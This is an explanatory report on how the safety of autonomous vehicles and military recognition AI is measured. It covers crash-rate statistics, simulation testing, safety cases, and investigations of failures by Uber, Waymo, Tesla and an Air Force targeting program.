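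| Show the rate is lower, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row gives the distance needed for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If the human rate is *H* and the cars' rate is λ, this distance is λ(2.49/(*H* − λ))², so it grows rapidly as the two rates get closer. Detecting a 5% reduction in deaths would take 215 billion miles.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving before release. Waymo has since reached almost exactly the RAND minimum in service, reporting 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. At the 2013 national rate for human drivers, that distance would involve about three deaths. The minimum assumes no deaths, and one would raise it to about 435 million miles. The national rate is also a poor match for Waymo's service, because it includes freeways, rural roads and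 motorcycles. Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven enough to compare fatal crashes separately.

### What the crash records show

Less severe crashes are common enough to compare Waymo's rate with the human rate. Waymo's figures through June 2026 imply the following counts. The intervals allow for chance variation in Waymo's crash counts but treat the human rate as exact.

| Crash outcome | Waymo | Expected at the human rate | Reduction (95% interval) |
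|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |

Waymo's crash data come from reports it must send to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. The human crash rates come from police records and mileage estimates for the same areas, excluding freeways, and are weighted towards the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. Waymo raises the human injury crash rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%.

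The comparison does not adjust for time of day, and Waymo's cities get little snow. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the figures measure an improvement over the current mix of drivers, not over sober and attentive ones. Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but it publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by insurers, made its own comparison using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Because companies must report far more minor incidents than human drivers do, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the written accounts of crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), they judged only 22% of 736 crashes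 across several companies likely to be police-reportable. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars.

Waymo's crash rate was 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas and years. The uncertainty from chance alone is roughly 59 to 75%, but the result also depends on which crashes the researchers counted. If they had counted 50% more Waymo crashes, the reduction would have been 52%. For injury crashes, they found a reduction of 81%, very close to Waymo's own figure.

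Teoh and colleagues warn that reading accounts by hand will become impractical as fleets grow. They could not calculate rates for other companies, which do not publish their driverless mileage.

Together, the two analyses are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than average drivers on the city streets where they operate. Waymo's larger dataset also supports a big reduction in serious-injury crashes. Deaths may well have fallen too, since speeding and drunk driving cause many of them, but the mileage is still too low to measure by how much.

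### Why an average can hide a hazard

Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles account for 89% of Waymo's miles, so the overall rate mostly reflects those three cities. In Austin, where driverless operation had just begun, IIHS found a crash rate 4% higher than human drivers'. The sample was too small to show whether the cars were really doing worse there. Waymo's later data, which cover 21 million miles in Austin, show 84% fewer injury crashes.

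The averages also exclude freeways, where speeds are higher and stopping is more dangerous. Analysts have pointed out that the results come from urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). A good record on those roads is weak evidence of safety in a snowy city or on a rural road.

Even within a familiar city, a rare condition can be dangerous without changing the average crash rate much. If Waymo's cars had ten times the human injury-crash rate in a situation that made up 0.1% of their driving, they would have about ten crashes in that situation over 271 million miles, which would be hard to notice among 183.

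New software raises the same problem. Suppose one version drives 5 million miles before the next replaces it. At Waymo's average rate, it would have about three injury crashes, compared with 19 at the human rate. This is enough to show that it is safer than human drivers, but not that it is as safe as the last version. If an update doubled the injury-crash rate, a standard test at the 5% level would miss the change nearly two times in three. Even at the human rate, there would be only about one serious-injury crash in 5 million miles, so having none would be very weak evidence of safety.

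Waymo pools data across software versions because splitting it would weaken the statistics. This is reasonable for measuring the service's overall effect. The company approves new releases through a separate process that includes simulation and other tests.

### Making rare events common

Simulation can provide far more test miles than road driving. By 2020, Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles but driven only about 20 million on roads, according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). However, most simulated driving is also uneventful, because safety-critical events are rare, a problem known as the curse of rarity.

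Importance sampling makes dangerous events more common in simulation, then corrects the estimated crash rate for the change. Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously once in 10,000 encounters, and the car being tested crashes in 5% of those cases. The crash rate is then five per million encounters. Estimating it to within 30%, with 90% confidence, takes about 30 crashes, or 6 million simulated encounters. If the simulator makes the driver cut in once in ten encounters, 30 crashes take about 6,000 encounters. Each crash then counts as one-thousandth of a crash, because the simulator made it a thousand times more likely.

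In general, if traffic *x* has probability *P*(*x*) on real roads and *Q*(*x*) in the test, then

estimated crash rate = (1/*n*) Σ *c*ᵢ · *P*(*x*ᵢ)/*Q*(*x*ᵢ)

where *c*ᵢ is 1 if simulation *i* ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. The average is correct for any *Q* that gives every possible crash some chance of occurring, but a bad choice makes the estimate very noisy. In a long drive, the weight is the product of the ratios for every altered decision, so a few simulations can end up dominating the result. Liu and Feng note that the variance can grow exponentially with the number of variables, which is why most earlier methods handled only short scenes with a few vehicles.

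In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to choose which surrounding vehicles' behaviour to alter and when. Most of the time, these vehicles behave as they do in recorded traffic. At selected moments, one makes a dangerous manoeuvre with a learned probability. Training rewards choices that reduce the variance of the estimated crash rate.

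Uncritical moments add noise to this training, as they did in the earlier gradient calculation. The "dense" part of the method is discarding them. In a related task, where the network was trained only to cause crashes, it made no progress until the team removed the uncritical steps, which were 99.3% of the total.

On a simulated two-lane highway, testing in natural traffic would have taken 190 million short drives to reach the chosen precision. The new method needed about 91,000, roughly 2,100 times fewer. Crashes were about 20,000 times as frequent in the altered traffic, but after weighting, the estimated crash rate matched the rate in natural traffic. The team also ran a real automated car among virtual vehicles on two test tracks.

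Feng and colleagues call the method unbiased, meaning that it gives the same average answer as their simulation of natural traffic. Any errors or omissions in that simulation therefore affect the estimate too. If real drivers cut in three times as often as the simulated ones, the estimated rate of crashes from cutting in will be a third of the true rate, however many tests the team runs. The method also requires a reliable way to recognize critical moments. It may be best used to compare software versions quickly, since the same simulated traffic can test each one.

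### Combining tests with other evidence

Developers also have evidence from design reviews, component tests and earlier systems. A safety case organizes such evidence into an argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The main claim might be that an underwater robot will hit something on no more than one mission in 1,000. Engineers break that claim down into claims about the robot's parts and support each with evidence.

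Suppose the robot passes 100 objects per mission and hits one in 50 of those its recognizer misses. To meet the target of no more than one collision per 1,000 missions, the recognizer must miss no more than one object in 2,000. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 6,000 independent objects without a miss, as many as the robot passes in 60 missions. Testing the whole system against the target would take about 3,000 missions without a collision. But the smaller test only helps if the figure of one in 50 is right, and it would be wrong if murky water both hid objects and made them harder to avoid.

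*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2022) develops this approach for learned components and tries it on simulated underwater robots and a real ground vehicle. It weights a classifier's errors by the operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of clear images and 10% of murky ones, its overall error is 1.9% when a tenth of the images are murky, but 4.6% when four-tenths are. A safety case that is sound in one harbour may therefore fail in another where murky images are more common.

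Bayesian methods can combine prior evidence and test results in one calculation. The difficulty is that an assessor can rarely justify a complete probability distribution for the failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference asks only for a few beliefs, then assumes the worst distribution consistent with them. In a simple case, the assessor has prior confidence θ that the failure rate is at most ε, and wants to claim that it is at most a larger value *p*. The worst case puts the remaining probability just above *p*. After *n* failure-free miles,

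confidence in the claim = θ / (θ + (1 − θ) · *e*^(−(*p* − ε)*n*))

Let *p* be the human death rate in the RAND report, and ε a tenth of it.

| Prior confidence θ | Failure-free miles for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 95% | none |

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* argues that prior knowledge can help substantially if the car's design gives strong grounds to expect safety. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise says that high prior confidence could make the required testing feasible. The table supports both claims, but it also shows the danger of relying on prior confidence, since an assessor who starts with 95% confidence needs no road evidence.

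### How much should prior evidence count?

Critics doubt that assessors can justify such strong beliefs. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, notes that the expensive analyses behind claims of very low accident rates are often wrong, and not because of bad intent. Even a small chance of error can matter more than the claimed rate. Suppose the claimed failure rate is one per billion hours, but there is a 1% chance that the analysis is flawed and the true rate is one per million. The expected rate is then about 11 per billion hours, almost all of it due to the possible flaw.

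A track record could justify some confidence. If a development method had met its safety target in all eight previous projects, and every success rate had seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance of success in the ninth would be 90%. According to the table, that could reduce the road test to 76 million miles, but only if the projects were similar. No driverless-car developer has a record of eight comparable systems with proven death rates, so a prior confidence of 90% is hard to defend on this basis.

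Staged deployment avoids having to prove everything at once. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes research in which a period of safe operation justifies a limited next period, and the limit grows as evidence accumulates. By the earlier formula, 100 million miles without a death would give a 95% chance of another 5 million without one. That is far too little evidence to prove a low death rate, but it may be enough to approve a small expansion.

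Software updates complicate safety testing because evidence about the old version may not apply to the new one. Some recent Bayesian methods carry over part of the earlier evidence if developers can argue that an update has improved safety. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* still recommends some road testing for every version.

The records must also be detailed enough to support the safety claim. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that either allows a car's planned path or intervenes. A needless intervention and a missed danger are both failures, but they have very different consequences. The researchers show that an assessor who knows only the number of failures can make dangerously optimistic claims, even when trying to be cautious. Recording the type of failure can require simulation, because after the monitor brakes, nobody can observe whether the car would have been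 safe otherwise.

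## Which failures in the field can be traced to thin or noisy data?

How far investigators can trace a failure's cause also depends on how detailed the records are. We can compare the cases below by asking whether the condition was rare or absent in the training data, whether the useful signal was weak, whether the system was confident when it was wrong, and whether design, rules or operations explain the failure better than thin or noisy data does.

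A link between a failure and thin or noisy data is "documented" here if an investigator, operator or developer has named the data as a cause. The link is "plausible" if it fits the known facts but nobody has confirmed it, and "unsupported" if the public evidence does not point to it.

### A targeting program meets a new sensor

The clearest case is a test of an experimental target-recognition program, which Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described in December 2021. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program did well with data from one sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile from an angle. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. On this data, the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of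 the time", but its confidence was 90%.

Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm, so the link to the data is documented. It is less certain how much of the drop came from the new angle, because the sensor and the number of missiles also changed. A new angle alone can cause a drop this large. Shaya's radar networks averaged 26% when the nearest training angle was 45 degrees away.

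The program's confidence did not reveal such a large error, but testing it on a handful of labelled images from the new sensor would have. A system that is right 90% of the time has only a 0.4% chance of getting three or more out of four independent images wrong.

Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, told Defense One that such brittleness comes from too much data from one vantage point and too little from others. Armed forces may hold huge amounts of overhead imagery and almost nothing from other angles. The missing images are hard to collect. Developers of driverless cars can film pedestrians from any side, but nobody can easily do the same with Chinese or Russian missiles.

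### Sonar, drones and an older missile system

In a sonar study from the University of Turku in Finland, image-recognition models failed on sonar images because the sensor data were poor. The study is one of six publications on military uses of AI brought together in *War Machine Learning* (Vasankari, 2026), a doctoral thesis by a former naval officer. The link between poor data and failure is also documented here, although the evidence comes from research and not from an accident at sea.

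The two cases need different remedies. The Air Force program needed examples from the new viewpoint. More sonar recordings of the same poor quality would help much less, because they would not lower the error floor. Vasankari recommends connecting data collection, labelling and operator feedback so that people notice bad recordings before training a model on them.

Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times leaves the final decision to strike to a human operator, according to Air Force Times. This limits the harm a recognition error can do. A representative of one company, Aero Center, said the purpose was to protect civilians. Because this is a restriction on use and not a failure, it provides no evidence about the training data. The operator's review may not help much if the operator has only the same blurred image as the software.

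A wrong classification is not in itself evidence of bad training data. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet that its computer had identified as an incoming missile, killing both crew members. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that a Royal Air Force inquiry blamed a combination of factors, including the way Patriot classified targets, the rules for firing, the battery's autonomous operation and the lack of an identifying signal from the Tornado. These findings don't establish a link to training data.

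### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in 2019.

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then more than 100 metres away, travelling at about 43 mph, and could have stopped in about 27 metres on a dry road. But the software classified her first as a vehicle, then alternately as an unknown object, a vehicle and a bicycle. Each time the class changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily into the car's path.

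Uber's design made this worse. The company was worried about false alarms, so it had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response. If hard braking could no longer prevent a collision, the car would only sound an alert and brake gently. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its software was driving. The safety operator was looking at her phone, and the NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors.

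Uber's software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The training data plausibly also contained few people pushing bicycles across dark roads, but the NTSB did not establish this. The documented explanation is how Uber designed and operated the system. Rare events had an indirect effect, because most alarms are false when real emergencies are rare, and Uber's delay was meant to deal with those false alarms.

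After the Tempe crash, Uber removed the braking delay, made the software keep an object's history when its classification changed, left Volvo's automatic braking on and put two people in each car. When Uber ran the new software on recordings of the crash, it began braking more than four seconds before impact.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street. The car stopped at first, then drove round the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and went past the bus's extended stop arm (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, covering an estimated 2,000 vehicles. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

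On 10 December 2025, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. In the US, a company must file a recall for a safety defect even if a software update can correct it. Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) is unusually specific. Its software included features to stop cars from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on.

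The documented explanation is therefore design. Sparse data could plausibly have contributed, since a learned predictor may have seen few stopped school buses, but Waymo does not say whether the change involved new training data. A weak signal is an unlikely cause of these errors because the cars had stopped or were stopping, so they had evidently detected the bus.

Between 5 and 17 November 2025, Waymo installed software that no longer prioritized making way for other vehicles over staying stopped for a school bus. By then, the company knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

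The Austin school district documented 19 violations, including one in which a car started moving while a student was crossing. Schools in Atlanta recorded another six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). On 20 November 2025, the Austin district's lawyer wrote that five violations had occurred since Waymo's letter of 5 November. Those five are weak evidence against the fix, because some cars did not receive it until 17 November.

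The district also demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., but Waymo disagreed (School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*). In early December, the district provided seven buses from different manufacturers for tests with two Waymo cars. Waymo said that the two sides had also collected data on various light patterns and conditions, and that its cars' performance had improved materially since the update (FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*). The choice of data suggests that Waymo saw recognizing bus lights as another possible weakness.

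An incident on 12 January 2026 had a different cause, an error by a remote assistant. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. The car sent an assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it, and there was no crash.

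The system requested help from a human and received a wrong answer, which the November 2025 update could not have prevented. The system was not overconfident, since it requested help. The weather was clear and it was daylight, so the conditions did not weaken the signal.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced a new inquiry into whether that update had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had counted took place after Waymo finished installing the update, so the update did not end the problem, though it may have reduced it. The faulty release had been in wide use for about two months of school before the update, and schools had been in session for about eight months since. If incidents had continued at the same rate, about 80% of them would have come after the update. A smaller majority could therefore mean that the rate had fallen, and the rate per mile would have fallen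 further if the fleet was driving more.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's trouble with road works also came back after a recall. On 18 May 2026, Waymo cars drove into active construction zones on freeways. In June the company recalled more than 3,800 vehicles (Dent, 2026, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*). Some of the cars had driven past ramp closure signs (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

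According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), the recall documents for a later defect list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. That week, three cars entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. A day later, another Waymo car tried to overtake police who were holding back traffic and drove briefly on the shoulder.

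California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. It called the company's driverless freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the DMV noted these incidents came after restrictions and corrective actions imposed following earlier incidents in May. The DMV will lift the ban when Waymo demonstrates an effective correction.

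Waymo then stopped all freeway driving, which it had allowed in five of its 13 operating areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). On 19 November it filed two more recalls, each of which appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the software remedy at the end of the month. It reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents.

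Scarce data plausibly played a part, since closures are temporary, their layouts vary, and Waymo describes the circumstances as unusual. The cars' maps may have contributed too. Waymo calls its detailed maps a "prior", meaning information the car combines with what its sensors detect. Suppose one freeway lane in 10,000 is closed, and a certain pattern of cones is 1,000 times as likely in a closed lane as in an open one. A car that combined these figures correctly would put the chance of a closure at only 9%. Waymo has not said that anything like this happened. Even if it did, a car should slow down for a 9% chance of meeting workers, so the rule for acting on the estimate would also be at fault.

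The other recall concerns police officers and emergency workers who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car was obeying an officer who was then temporarily obstructed from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The car's mistake may resemble the one in Tempe, where Uber's software discarded what it had already observed. If so, remembering the officer's last instruction might help more than training on more examples of hand signals. Waymo completed the update for this recall on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

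### Tesla's cameras in glare and fog

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes using cameras alone. The driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. NHTSA began investigating FSD on 17 October 2024, after four crashes in reduced visibility. By 18 March 2026, when the agency published *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), it had identified nine such crashes, one of them fatal.

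FSD includes software meant to detect when the cameras no longer have a clear view. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this software did not detect conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. NHTSA found more such crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

The weak signal and the failure to recognize it are therefore documented, although NHTSA has not reached a final conclusion about a defect. Rarity is a poor explanation for the failure, because the agency calls these conditions common and Tesla's fleet has driven billions of miles. More training images might help the software recognize that glare has blinded a camera, but they cannot supply information about a car that the camera did not record.

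The decision to use only cameras is a plausible cause. Tesla began removing radar from its system in mid-2021. On 2 July 2026, NHTSA requested all material related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us" and asked how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). The document's title is suggestive but does not establish that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

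Tesla started work on an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash and seven months after the crash itself. By Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes, so it would probably not have changed the other six. In April 2025, Tesla said that another technique, direct photon counting, eliminates glare. Almost a year later, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had installed it or in which cars.

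In March 2026 the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. This is the step that usually comes before a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. The analysis was still under way in July.

### How the cases compare

The table rates each possible explanation by the evidence for it.

| Case | Condition rare or absent in training | Weak signal | Confident but wrong | Design, rules or operations |
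|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force prototype | documented | unsupported | documented | unsupported |
| Turku sonar models | unsupported | documented | unsupported | plausible |
| Uber, Tempe | plausible | unsupported | unsupported | documented |
| Waymo, school buses | plausible | plausible | plausible | documented |
| Waymo, closed lanes | plausible | plausible | plausible | plausible |
| Waymo, hand signals | plausible | documented | plausible | plausible |
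| Tesla, poor visibility | unsupported | documented | documented | plausible |

Only the Air Force case has a documented shortage of the right training data. The person who reported it belonged to the organization that had chosen the data, and nobody was hurt in the experiment he described. Companies under investigation have more reason to describe a specific software fault they have already corrected. The pattern in the table may therefore partly reflect who explained each failure.

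The school-bus row combines failures with different causes. In 2025, cars drove on because a prediction conflicted with a rule, and in January 2026 a car drove on because a person gave it the wrong answer. An analyst who counted both as "failed to recognize a school bus" might recommend more pictures of buses, which would not have prevented either failure.

### How operators respond

Operators can restrict where a system works, collect data on the conditions in which it failed, retrain the model, or add a rule. The road cases involved several of these measures.

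| Case | Vehicles | Response | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | one test car | software changes, second operator | division sold in 2021 |
| Waymo, school buses | 3,067 in the 2025 recall | new priority between rules, data on bus lights | inquiry into 2,895 vehicles opened November 2026 |
| Waymo, construction zones, June 2026 | more than 3,800 | restrictions and corrective actions | similar incidents from October |
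| Waymo, closed lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | no freeway driving | software remedy in development |
| Waymo, hand signals | 4,488 | software update | installed by 6 November 2026 |
| Tesla, poor visibility | about 3.2 million | update to the detection of poor visibility | engineering analysis under way in July 2026 |

Narrowing the operational design domain is the fastest remedy. If Waymo keeps its cars off freeways, they cannot drive into a closed freeway lane, whatever their networks have learned. Waymo can apply such a limit to every car at once because it owns them all and chooses their routes. Tesla's customers choose where to drive, so Tesla depends more on the system recognizing bad conditions and on the driver responding.

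Austin's proposed school-hours ban would have cut Waymo's service by more than eight hours each school day, including both rush hours. NHTSA took the proposal seriously enough that Tanya Topka, the director of its defects office, asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving at those times or planned to. Waymo chose to correct the software while its cars kept driving, so children remained exposed to any fault the correction missed.

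A restriction can also cut off new data. While Waymo's driverless cars stay off freeways, they encounter no new freeway closures, so the company has to rely on old recordings, staged closures, human-driven cars and simulation. Waymo says it simulates tens of billions of miles, with other traffic reacting to its car. Simulation can reveal failures in many more closure layouts than the fleet has encountered, as long as the simulated closures resemble real ones.

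Rules are useful when the right action is known in advance. For example, a car should remain stopped for a school bus with its stop arm out, and it doesn't need driving data to learn this. But the rule works only if the car recognizes the stop arm, which may depend on examples of different buses and lights. This is a good reason to use both rules and data, as Waymo did in Austin.

### Did the fixes hold?

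The best evidence would be the number of failures per encounter before and after the change, counted the same way. If cars had been passing one in every 500 stopped buses, it would take about 1,500 independent encounters without a violation to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen, and about 15,000 to show that it had fallen tenfold. A count of violations without the number of encounters is not enough to establish that the rate fell, and neither is a company's statement that performance has improved.

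Freeway closures show how long this might take. Waymo had 11 incidents in 40 days, or about one every 3.6 days. With the same amount of freeway driving, 11 days without an incident would be enough to show that the rate had fallen, but showing a tenfold reduction would take about 109. The true figures are probably higher. If the three incidents on 9 November all happened at the Burlingame closure, with cars running similar software, they are closer to one independent event than to three. Counting them as one raises the figures to about 13 and 133 days.

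It also matters whether anyone besides the company can count failures. Austin's school buses carry cameras that film vehicles passing their stop arms, so the district can detect violations without relying on Waymo. NHTSA has no such check on Tesla. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from consistently identifying crashes that occurred with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes some crashes may therefore have gone unreported. This possible underreporting would make a fall in reported crashes hard to interpret.

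### Why the training data stay hidden

Regulators investigate what a vehicle does, how dangerous it is and whether the remedy works, and they can establish all of this without seeing any training data. The recall form has a field for the cause of a defect, but Waymo left it blank in the school-bus filing and put its explanation in the description of the defect. There it cited a change in prediction but did not say how many stopped buses the software had learned from.

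Companies regard their training data as a commercial secret, and armed forces often classify theirs. The data can also change between software releases, so an investigator would need the exact data used to train the version that failed. Even a complete list of files might not reveal how thin the data was, because 10,000 frames of closed lanes could all come from the same three nights.

To show that a shortage of data caused a failure, a developer would have to train two versions of the same system, one with extra examples of the missing condition, and compare them on new cases. But the public evidence on road vehicles comes from updates that changed several things at once. Uber changed its braking logic, object tracking and response delay before it replayed the Tempe recordings. Waymo's school-bus update included other improvements to behaviour around buses, so even a sharp fall in violations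 would not show which change caused it.

An improvement after adding data does not prove that a lack of data caused the original failure. If Waymo's cars become better at recognizing active signals after training on its recordings of bus lights, that will not show that too few examples caused the violations in the autumn of 2025, when the cars had already begun to stop.
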